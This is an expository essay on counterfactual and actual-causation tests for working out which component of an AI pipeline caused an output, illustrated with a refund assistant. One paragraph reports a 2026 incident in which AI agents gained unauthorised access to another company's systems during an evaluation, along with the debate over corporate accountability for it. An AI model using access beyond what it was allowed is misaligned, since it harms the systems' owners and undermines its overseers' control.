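# Counterfactual tests for locating the component responsible for an AI system's output

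## The question, and the parts of a system that can answer it

Many AI systems consist of several parts. A learned model may write an answer, hand-written rules may take over when the model fails, a monitor may check the answer before it goes out, and a person may review whatever the monitor holds back. It can be hard to tell which part caused a given output. Counterfactual tests compare the actual output with what the system would have produced if one part had behaved differently. The best known is the but-for test, which counts a part as a cause if the output would not have occurred without it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, and engineers apply a version of it whenever they switch something off to see what breaks. The test can miss a cause when a backup would have produced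 the same output.

People have different reasons for asking which part was responsible. An operator wants to know what to repair, and will waste money replacing the model if the fallback rules would have made the same mistake. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing teams of machines under AI control, adds an insurer who has to price the loss, a regulator who wants an explanation, and a supplier whose own part is under suspicion. Someone who certifies a system asks before anything has gone wrong, and wants to know what each part contributes and what would happen if it failed. The owner of a safeguard wants credit for the harm it prevented.

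Which component caused an AI system's output can affect who must pay compensation for harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the maker of the whole. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, courts must presume the link when the damage is typical of the defect, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the link is likely. The defendant may rebut the presumption. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is in the European Union's example, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and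 the loss of non-professional data. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability under it, so a refund that a shop's software paid by mistake would not be covered.

The word "responsible" has several senses, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated with a drunken sea captain, an example Deborah Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible in four ways: for his passengers' safety (a role), for the loss of the ship (a cause), legally in court, and morally for the deaths. He blamed the winter storms, which could be responsible only in the causal sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies these distinctions to AI. It holds that an AI system can have tasks and be causally responsible for an outcome, but cannot be legally liable or morally responsible. Something is causally responsible if it was a cause, even if it was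 not the only or most important one. Moral responsibility also requires control and knowledge. For example, a driver who runs a stop sign during a heart attack causes the crash but may deserve no blame. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for legal liability, whereas Johnson describes strict liability as applying to people with no causal connection to the event. On either view, causation alone does not establish liability or blame, and counterfactual tests address only causation.

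Intuition is a poor substitute for a test because it can favour the component nearest the outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents were components of the same AI system, and participants attributed more causality to the one nearer the outcome. The last component in a pipeline is often a monitor or reviewer that may have changed nothing. Porter and colleagues describe a similar tendency to hold the nearest human responsible. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. They grant that she was negligent, but the engineering failures were also well documented.

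### Components, causal models and interventions

A component is any part of a system that somebody can change separately from the rest. It can be a whole model, an attention head (a small unit inside a language model that moves information between positions in the text), a fallback rule, a monitor or a human reviewer. This is broader than the definition in the European directive, which covers an "item" integrated into or interconnected with a product and probably would not include a reviewer.

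To work out what would happen if a component behaved differently, one needs a causal model, which consists of variables and equations. A variable stands for something that can take different values. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that directly influence it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Gas level and flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the igniter is 1 if someone presses it, and "meat on" is 1 if there is meat on the grill:

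Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Variables whose values come from outside the model, such as whether anyone put the meat on, are called exogenous, and a full set of their values is called a context. The equations determine the values of the other variables, which are called endogenous.

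An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets everything downstream respond. Formally, this means replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value. Suppose someone forces the flame to 1, perhaps by burning kerosene. "Flame = 1" replaces the old equation and the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change affects only downstream variables. A cook who observes a low flame may reasonably infer that the gas is low, but learns nothing about the gas by forcing the flame down.

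The equations describe what would happen under every possible intervention but, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, not what actually happened. An investigator therefore also needs the actual values, which for a software system usually come from its logs.

### A refund assistant

For example, an online shop might have a refund assistant with four components. A learned model, M, reads each request and drafts a decision. A rule-based fallback, R, runs only if M returns nothing. A monitor, V, gives the draft a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is 0.8 or more. A human, H, sees only the blocked drafts and decides those cases. A customer asks for her money back, and M approves the refund. R would also have approved it. V scores the draft 0.1, so H never sees it.

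| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | What the model returns: approve, refuse or none | M = m | approve |
| R | What the fallback returns | R = r if M = none; otherwise none | none |
| D | The draft that reaches the monitor | D = M if M ≠ none; otherwise R | approve |
| S | The draft's risk score | S = risk(D) | 0.1 |
| V | 1 if the monitor blocks, 0 if it does not | V = 1 if S ≥ 0.8; otherwise 0 | 0 |
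| H | The human's decision | H = h if V = 1; otherwise none | none |
| O | The output | O = D if V = 0; otherwise H | approve |

The lower-case letters belong to the context. On this request, m is what the model returns, r is what the rule would return if it ran, and h is what the human would decide if asked, while "risk" gives the score for each possible draft. Here m and r are both "approve", an approval scores 0.1, and any other draft also scores below 0.8. If neither M nor R returns anything, the output is "none" and no money moves.

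The shop can establish r afterwards by running the rule on the old request. It is harder to establish h, because nobody asked H. The table also simplifies the monitor by assuming that it responds only to the decision in the draft. A monitor that also responds to the wording might score R's approval differently from M's.

### Choices that come before a test

The table records the output as "approve", but the customer received an email at 14:02, in M's phrasing. Had M returned nothing, R would have sent a stock letter, perhaps a minute later. Whether that letter would have been the same output depends on how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. David Lewis (2000) concluded in *Causation As Influence* that there is no determinate answer to how much change is too much. Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw, would have died eventually if he had not been hanged, but he would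 have died a different death. R could have supplied the output if it is defined as "approved", but only M could have supplied it if the definition includes the time and wording.

The finer description therefore seems to save the but-for test, but Lewis also pointed out that it makes too many things count as causes. A large dinner slows the absorption of a poison, so the exact manner of the victim's death depends on the dinner too. Likewise, V takes a moment to score each draft, so if the description is precise enough about time, the output depends on the monitor's speed and on how busy the server was. Lewis's remedy was to ignore negligible differences and compare the sizes of the rest. This works tolerably for rocks and bottles, but it is harder to apply to a refund, because a minute's delay and a changed sentence have no common scale.

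Du and Chen take a more practical approach and have the operator declare the outcome as a condition that is either true or false of the recorded state, such as a robot coming closer to a person than a set distance. An accountant tracing the money would declare "O = approve". A lawyer dealing with a promise that M wrote into the email would need a condition about the wording. The investigator should not enter both descriptions as separate variables. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a woman who says "hello" loudly. No intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it, so a model with one variable for saying "hello" and another for saying it loudly would contain impossible combinations.

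A test also needs a contrast, which is the alternative that the investigator compares with what actually happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) discusses Jane, who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Her smoking promoted the cancer compared with not smoking, but worked against it compared with heavy smoking. Some philosophers conclude that causal claims have the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*", where c* and e* are the alternatives. Others reply that ordinary claims such as "the short circuit caused the fire" mention no alternatives, and that a plain counterfactual test still gives a definite answer about Jane.

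An engineer has to make this choice whoever is right about the metaphysics, because an intervention on M must replace the approval with something. If the replacement is a refusal, R stays off and the refusal goes to the monitor. If the replacement is "none", R starts up and drafts an approval. These are two different experiments on the same component, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same result. The contrast chosen for the output also matters. Someone who asks why the assistant approved the refund rather than refusing it will look first at M, while someone who asks why it paid at once rather than passing the case to H will look at V and its threshold.

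The remaining choice is how finely to divide the system. Treating M and R as a single "drafting service" hides the fallback, while splitting M into the underlying model, its instructions and the shop policy it looked up turns one candidate into three. Halpern and Hitchcock show how much this choice can matter with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. A causal model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering cannot distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's unless it also has variables for whose rock hits the bottle. In general, a causal model can separate two candidates only if it contains something that would have differed had the other one been the cause. In the refund model, R meets this condition because its value is "none" when the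 fallback waits and "approve" when it runs. A log of final decisions alone would not record that difference.

This approach makes causal claims relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that one event may cause another in one model but not in a closely related one. They count this as an advantage because it turns the dispute into an argument about which model represents the world better. A critic could object that what caused what should not depend on anyone's choice of variables. Part of the answer is that once an investigator has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and anyone who can run the interventions can check them. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether a verdict changes as variables are added to the model. It has a good claim to acceptance if it stays the same.

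A current dispute concerns which parts of a system an inquiry should include as variables. In 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an evaluation run by OpenAI. Much of the public discussion said the agents had gone rogue. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects that treating the agents' autonomy as the cause obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who concentrate on model behaviour and leave out the design environment and management's decisions risk making the company's defence for it. Both pieces are advocacy, and adding a variable for management does not show that management made the difference.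 But they are right that an inquiry can identify only agents as causes if agents are its only variables.

### Four patterns

Small changes to the refund assistant produce four situations that a good test has to tell apart.

Suppose first that the rule has a lower spending limit, so R would have refused this request. M approves it, and no other component would have drafted an approval if M had not. M is then the only decisive component, and the but-for test handles this kind of case well.

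Now suppose that the shop runs M and R side by side on every request and drafts an approval if either approves. In this case, both approve. This is overdetermination, where two components each produce the output and either would have been enough. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate it with a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each sufficient to burn the forest. In such cases, neither candidate is more clearly a cause than the other, and Lewis thought it unclear whether to call each one a cause or only the combination.

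An output isn't necessarily overdetermined when both components ran. Lewis describes soldiers who hear a sergeant and a major shout the order to advance at the same moment. They always obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. If the shop ran both components but used R's answer only when M gave none, the log would show two approvals, but only M's would have determined what happened to the draft. An investigator therefore has to know both what the components answered and how the system combines their answers.

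In the assistant as the shop built it, R is a standby backup. M's answer reaches the monitor and also keeps R from starting. This is preemption, in which one component produces the output and thereby stops another from producing it. In the textbook case of Suzy and Billy, Billy does throw his rock, whereas R never runs. Without M's answer, the refund would still go out, because R would then run. Halpern and Pearl's formal test for an actual cause deals with such cases by holding some variables fixed while changing others.

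The same refund also contains the fourth pattern, later in the system. V was a silent monitor: it scored the draft and let it through. H was also in place but never received a draft to review. If the shop had removed V, the customer would have received the same refund. On this evidence V looks idle, even though it would have blocked the draft at a score of 0.8.

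## Testing one component when a backup exists

To test one component of a system that may have a backup, an investigator may have to remove it twice. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the causal model and fill in the actual values, usually from the logs.
2. Remove the component and see whether the output changes. If it does, the component was a cause.
3. If the output stays the same, look for other components that behaved differently once this one was gone.
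4. Hold those backups at what they actually did. For a standby backup, that means keeping it switched off.
5. Remove the component again. If the output now changes, the component was a cause.

The first two steps alone make up the but-for test. In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as something that comes before its effect and without which the effect would never have existed. *Causes and Explanations* recounts that David Lewis gave the idea a formal basis in 1973 by comparing the actual world with other possible worlds.

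These are the results for the refund assistant, where removing a component means making it return "none":

| Intervention | Fallback R | Draft D | Output O |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | none | approve | approve |
| Remove M | approve | approve | approve |
| Remove R | none | approve | approve |
| Remove M and hold R at "none" | none | none | none |
| Make M refuse | none | refuse | refuse |

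Removing either component alone doesn't prevent the approval, so neither is responsible under the but-for test, even though one of them wrote the approval the customer received.

The last row shows that the result depends on what M's approval is compared with. If M had refused, the outcome would have been a refusal, but if M had been absent, R would have approved anyway. In the formal version of the but-for test, a component is a cause if any of its possible values would have changed the outcome, so M would count as a cause if the model includes "refuse" among M's possible values. To test only the effect of removal, an investigator restricts M to two values, "approve" and "none".

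Lewis handled some cases of this kind by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them and each depends on the one before. Here, the arrival of M's answer at the monitor depended on M, and the refund depended on that arrival. If the answer had been lost on the way, R would have stayed off because M had already returned something. The chain therefore makes M a cause. This approach fails when the backup is already on its way. *Causes and Explanations* describes an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright, in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Most people, and many juries, would call fire A the cause, yet the destruction of the house does not depend on fire A directly or through a chain, since fire B would have destroyed it anyway.

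### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned the idea of holding things fixed into a formal definition, which they published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave a third and simpler version. Let X = x be the suspected cause, where X may be one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

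- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where the arrows stand for interventions and ¬φ means that φ does not happen.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

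The variables in W are the witness. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

M's approval meets all three conditions. M approved and the refund went out, which satisfies AC1. For AC2, the witness is R at its actual value, "none", which records that R's answer was not sent. With R held at "none", removing M leaves the monitor with an empty draft and no refund goes out, as the fourth row of the table shows. AC3 holds automatically for a single variable.

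R fails AC1 because it never approved anything. It may be fairer to ask whether having a fallback in place was a cause. This can be tested with a variable K, which is 1 if the shop has installed the fallback and 0 if not. K was actually 1, and setting it to 0 does not stop the refund, whichever other variables the investigator holds at their actual values, because M's approval still goes through. Changing K and M together stops the refund, but so does changing M alone with R held at "none". The pair therefore fails AC3, and the fallback is not part of a cause.

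In the fourth row, M and R are both silent. This contradicts R's equation, under which R runs whenever M returns nothing, so one might object that the case could not happen. *Causes and Explanations* defends this kind of supposition with the two fires: the house does depend on fire A if firefighters reach it after fire A would have arrived but before fire B does. The supposition is easier to accept in software, because fallback services do crash and an engineer can create the situation by disabling the fallback and running the request again.

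However, holding variables fixed can also identify causes that few people would accept. In a well-known example, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Suppose the causal model has a variable for whether the train used the left track, which is actually "no". If that variable is held at "no" while the switch is set to the left, the train never arrives, so the flip caused the arrival by Halpern's definition. If the model instead has variables for whether each track is blocked, the flip is not a cause, because both tracks were clear and the train would have arrived with either switch setting. The same problem arises when a load balancer sends a request to one of two identical copies of an AI model.

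This should worry anyone who accepts the verdict on M, because the equations have the same form. Removing M brings in R, just as changing the switch brings in the left track. Halpern handles the railway case by discounting witnesses that require something abnormal, such as a train not taking the track its switch is set to. But a fallback that fails to start is abnormal too. We can better distinguish the cases by what else each component could have done. M could have refused, and then the customer would not have got her money, whereas the switch has only two settings and the train arrives under both.

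### When both components approve

In the overdetermined version of the assistant, M and R both approve the refund, and either approval is enough. If one is removed, the refund still goes through because of the other. Holding other components at their actual values doesn't change this, because the remaining component did actually approve. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, neither approval is a cause on its own. The two together are a cause, because removing both stops the refund and removing only one does not. Halpern calls each approval "part of a cause".

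Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each approval is a separate cause of the refund, because an investigator may set the other variables to values they did not actually have. If R had not approved, the refund would have depended on M. The same reasoning shows that R's approval is a cause.

This freedom needs a limit, and the 2001 definition's limit was too weak. In an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version requires the outcome to still occur when the investigator makes only some of the supposed changes. If C does not shoot and B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no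 longer counts. The 2015 version avoids the problem more simply, because it does not let the investigator suppose that B shot.

Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, and he later suggested treating "a cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms. The distinction can still help an operator choose a repair. If the shop had required both approvals, each would have been a but-for cause, and correcting either component would have stopped a mistaken refund. Where either approval is enough, the operator has to correct both components. Under the earlier definitions each approval is a cause in both arrangements, so the operator cannot tell from the verdict alone which repair is needed.

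### What the model has to record

In the case of Suzy and Billy, where Suzy's rock arrived first, the simplest model has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle:

Bottle shatters = Suzy throws or Billy throws

This is the same equation as for two components whose approvals are each enough, so the 2015 definition makes the two throws a joint cause. With a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle, the equations become:

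Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and supposes that Suzy did not throw, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

A shop could easily design logs that omit the same information as the simpler model. If it runs both components but uses R's answer only when M gives none, a log of their answers shows two approvals, just as it would if either approval were enough. An investigator therefore cannot use that log to tell preemption from overdetermination. The log also needs a field for each component that records whether the system delivered its answer to the monitor. R's field is "no", and the investigator can hold it there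 while removing M. The refund disappears, so M is the cause.

If the shop did not record deliveries, an engineer can still find out how the system combines answers by running a request that M refuses and R approves. The system that gives M's answer priority will refuse, while the one that needs only one approval will pay. The test works only if the shop has not changed the code since the original request.

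Adding variables can also shift blame. Halpern discusses a forest fire in which lightning and a dropped match were each enough to start the fire. He adds a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", whose actual value is "no", and lets the fire depend on the lightning and this new variable. Now the lightning is the only cause, and the match is not even part of one. Halpern considers this result desirable because the modeller has shown an interest in whether the fire was due to lightning. It is less attractive in a dispute between suppliers. The supplier of R could propose a variable for "R approved and M did not", and the same reasoning would make M solely responsible for a refund that both approved.

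Such a proposal can be tested, because an equation implies what will happen under an intervention. If the draft depends on the new variable, forcing that variable to "no" while M is silent and R approves should stop the refund. If the shop's code instead computes the draft directly from the two answers and only writes the proposed variable to the log afterwards, forcing it to "no" will change nothing, and the supplier's equation is false. The delivery variable passes this test in the system that prefers M's answer, provided the code does pass one answer on and discard the other.

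Even when the equations are true, the choice of variables can change the verdict. Halpern (2018) showed in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that, under the 2005 definition, repeatedly adding variables can make the answer to "was this a cause?" alternate between yes and no forever, even if all the relations already in the model are preserved. If the definition also accounts for how normal each supposed situation is, adding variables can change the answer from yes to no but never back. An investigator who reports that M was a cause should therefore also report which variables the model contained.

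### Whether preemption needs proof

Sjur Dyrkolbotn thinks that Halpern's definition excuses some components too easily. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), he imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one, though either could have given any amount. Bob dies, but he would have lived without Julie's dose, so Julie is a but-for cause. Jane's dose makes no difference, whichever other facts are held fixed, and adding it to Julie's would violate minimality. Under the definition, Jane is therefore neither a cause nor part of one.

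Dyrkolbotn then changes what Julie could have done. Suppose her only alternative was to give half a dose. Changing her action alone would not have saved Bob, because her half and Jane's would still have killed him. Only changing both actions would have saved him, which makes Jane part of the cause. But everyone acted exactly as before, and it is hard to see why Jane's responsibility should depend on an option that Julie did not take.

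The refund assistant can produce the same result. Suppose the shop adds the scores from M and R and pays the refund if the total is at least 1. M scores the request 1 and R scores it 0.5. If M's score can fall to 0, M is the only cause of the refund. If the supplier limits M to scores of 0.5 or more, R becomes part of the cause. An update that introduced this limit would therefore change whether R counts as part of the cause, even if every score on this request stayed the same.

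Dyrkolbotn proposes that preemption must be proved. If a component would have been decisive had some of the known causes been different, it should count as a cause unless there is evidence that it was blocked. That evidence must come from a variable that is not itself a cause. In Billy's case, the fact that his rock did not hit the bottle is such evidence. In Jane's case there is none, because Julie's larger dose did not stop Jane's dose from entering Bob's body.

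Dyrkolbotn also criticizes how Halpern's definition explains why Billy's throw was not a cause. The explanation relies on a scenario in which Billy throws, Suzy does not, and Billy's rock misses, even though Billy never misses in the model. Dyrkolbotn prefers the simpler explanation that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and so did not help to break it.

A defender of the definition could reply that the verdict on Jane depends on treating Julie's dose as indivisible. Suppose the model has a separate variable for each half of Julie's dose. Removing any two of the three half-doses would then have saved Bob, but removing only one would not, so Jane's half becomes part of a cause under Halpern's own definition. The dispute is again about which model is better, as Halpern and Pearl intended.

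A defender can also distinguish making a difference from contributing. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. By his definition, only the larger polluter is a cause if it could have dumped nothing. He admits that the right answer is unclear and that the usual legal aim is to hold both companies accountable, and he suggests grading their responsibility instead. The narrower verdict may be more useful to someone deciding what to repair, because if M's score of 1 was a mistake, correcting R would not have stopped the payment.

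The two sides agree about standby backups, because the fact that R produced no output is the kind of evidence Dyrkolbotn asks for. They also agree when the log has no delivery fields, since both components are then parts of the cause under Halpern's definition. Dyrkolbotn's rule is most useful when one party controls the records, because a supplier that says another component preempted its own would have to produce the variable that shows it.

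### Sufficient sets

Lawyers also deal with backups by using the NESS test, which Wright named for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. M's approval and the monitor's decision not to block were together enough for the refund, and the monitor's decision would not have been enough alone. M's approval is therefore a cause, even though R was waiting as a backup. When both M and R approve, each approval is necessary to its own sufficient set, so each is a cause.

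The difficulty is defining "sufficient." Billy's accurate throw guaranteed that the bottle would break, whatever Suzy did. If sufficiency only requires guaranteeing the result, Billy's throw is a cause after all.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) combines six possible meanings of sufficiency with two of necessity to produce twelve definitions of causation. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition for ordinary outcomes, where a single variable takes a certain value, but none is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 version. Halpern reached his 2015 definition largely by considering examples, so this result supports it independently by showing that it is one exact way of stating the idea behind NESS.

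Beckers prefers a different definition from this family, which requires sufficiency along a network. A set of conditions must guarantee each step toward the outcome, whatever values the variables outside the network take, and each step must have actually occurred. Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits the bottle, and the hit guarantees that the bottle breaks. Billy's throw has no such route to the outcome because his rock never hit the bottle. Something is a cause if it belongs to a set that is sufficient in this sense and if, with some alternative in its place, the set would not be sufficient along that network or any part of it.

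Halpern's 2015 definition and Beckers's definition give different results when people act on orders. In Rosenberg and Glymour's example, a gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting someone. They always obey, all of them fire, and any one shot would have killed the victim. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so he is a but-for cause. Under Halpern's definition, the others are not causes, because none of their shots makes a difference when the leader's action is held fixed, and adding their shots to his action would violate minimality. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. Under Beckers's definition, every shooter is a cause, because each shot was enough to kill the victim and not firing it would not have been enough.

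A component that copies another's answer is in the same position as the gang member. Suppose R repeats whatever M decides, and the shop pays if either approves. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only M is a cause of the payment. That result is useful to an engineer, since correcting M would also correct R, but it would be less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether R acted as an independent check.

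The table gives the verdicts for four arrangements, all with removal as the contrast and the deliveries recorded where they matter.

| Arrangement | But-for test | 2015 definition | 2001 and 2005 definitions | Sufficiency along a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R waits and runs only if M is silent | neither | M | M | M |
| Both run, and the shop uses R's answer only if M gives none | neither | M | M | M |
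| Both run, and either approval is enough | neither | M and R jointly | M and R, each | M and R, each |
| R copies M, and either approval is enough | M | M | M and R, each | M and R, each |

All the definitions that go beyond the but-for test agree on preemption, as long as the model has the right variables. An investigator therefore does not need to settle the philosophical dispute to determine whether M or a silent fallback produced an output. The choice of definition matters when more than one component actually delivered an approval.

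### The cost of the search

The second condition in Halpern's definition requires only that some witness exists, but finding one may require trying many sets of variables. The refund assistant has five variables besides M and the output, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets to hold fixed when testing M. With 30 such variables, there would be more than a billion.

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. Checking a proposed witness is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For causes made up of several variables, the problem is Dᵖ-complete, because one must also show that no smaller set of them would suffice. The problem is harder under the earlier definitions, at the next level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the 2001 version and D₂ᵖ-complete for the 2005 one). Under them, even checking a proposed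 witness can take a long search, because the outcome must stay the same under many combinations of partial changes.

Few pipelines have enough separate components for the search to become a problem, but it does when the variables are the parts of a neural network or the steps of a long run. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with random sampling. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, repeatedly chooses some suspects to change and some other variables to hold at their actual values, then runs the causal model both with the suspects changed and with them left as they were. Halpern's definition requires one set that reveals a dependence, whereas this method scores each suspect by averaging over all the sets it draws.

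Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. The bank turns down Alice, who has bad credit. Under the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection, because a man with her credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would still have been rejected. But Alice did not fail a check. If we hold that fact fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan, while changing her credit does not.

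Urbaniak and colleagues then made the bank's behaviour partly random, so that it checked 20 percent of women and skipped 10 percent of men. Their method gave Alice's gender a score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199. When they stopped holding the failed check at its actual value, the order reversed, to 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit, so sampling alone did not produce the intended ranking.

The larger test problems combined many copies of the Suzy and Billy case, with an outcome that required every bottle to break. Within an hour, exhaustive search could not get past 17 variables, where it faced 65,025 combinations of suspects and witnesses. The sampling method reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings, and was right more than 85 percent of the time up to at least about 60 variables. At matched settings, its accuracy averaged 94 percent when it held witnesses fixed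 and 86 percent when it did not.

Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark favoured the method. Every variable had two values, each bottle was independent of the others, and any set that contained a working witness also worked. They also compared the method with plain enumeration, not with the solver-based tools that other researchers have built for the same search. The method needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened, and users cannot tell from the scores whether that model is wrong. Users must also choose how often to draw each set, and that choice can change the ranking. In the worst case, only one of the possible sets reveals the dependence, and sampling takes about as long as trying them all. A score of zero after a limited number of runs may therefore mean only that the sampler never drew the right set.

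## Dividing responsibility among several components

A shop that knows which components caused a mistaken refund may still not know how to split the loss between their suppliers, or which component to repair first. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the problem with an election among eleven voters. Under the 2001 definition, every voter is a cause of Mr B's victory if he wins 11–0, and each of his six supporters is a cause if he wins 6–5. A single vote clearly mattered more in the close election, but a yes-or-no verdict cannot express that difference.

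Four measures can help divide responsibility among several components. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close a component came to being decisive. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides an outcome into shares. Birnbaum importance, from reliability engineering, identifies where an improvement would help most. The synergy residual measures how far a harm depended on components acting as backups for each other. As before, removing M or R means making it return "none", unless another contrast is given.

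### Degree of responsibility

The formula is

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that an investigator must change before the outcome depends on the component. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

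When M and R both approve the refund and either approval is enough, one approval must be removed before the other becomes decisive, so each component has degree of responsibility 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this degree to measure fault tolerance, since a component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives an example from hardware verification. A specification requires that every request eventually receives a grant, and the system issues three grants after one request. The specification is still satisfied if any one grant is deleted, so the usual check treats all three as irrelevant, even though each has degree 1/3.

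Published versions of the measure give different results for standby backups. In the original 2004 version, k is the number of variables that the investigator changes from their actual values. To show that M caused the refund, the investigator holds R at "none", the value it actually returned. Holding R there doesn't count as a change, and the investigator changes nothing else, so k is 0 and M has degree 1.

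*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a later version that fits Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause. It sets the degree of responsibility at 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number in the witness. M is the cause and R is the witness, so k is 2 and M has degree 1/2. Chockler's 2016 review also counts the whole witness and gives the same result. R has degree 0 in all these versions because it is not a cause.

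Both numbers appear in the 2004 paper. Its introduction gives Suzy degree 1/2 for breaking the bottle, while a later example gives her degree 1 if the model records whose rock hit. Chockler and Halpern add that her degree falls back to 1/2 if we rule out cases where Billy throws and misses, because we must then suppose that he did not throw. Similarly, if we rule out cases where R fails to start, we must suppose that the shop never installed it. This departs from what actually happened, so M's degree falls to 1/2.

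The 2004 version suits someone who wants to know which component produced the refund. Counting the witness makes the degree depend on whether a backup was available, but it also lets a supplier lower its own degree by adding a backup. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an assassin who poisons a victim's water and would have tried again a moment later if he had not done it then. His degree is 1/2, but it would have been 1 if he had planned only one attempt. They propose leaving an agent's own variables out of the witness count. A firm that supplied both M and R would then have degree 1 for the refund, while a firm that supplied only M would still have 1/2.

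### The Shapley value

Suppose someone builds the system by adding its components one at a time, in random order, and notes how much each one raises the probability of the outcome. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out component i. n is the number of components, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the probability of the outcome when only the components in S are present. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the components in S come before i in a random order.

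M and R can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises the probability of a refund from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each component a Shapley value of 1/2, although R never ran. If R would succeed only 80% of the time, it adds 0.8 when it comes first and leaves 0.2 for M. M's value is then (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and R's is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

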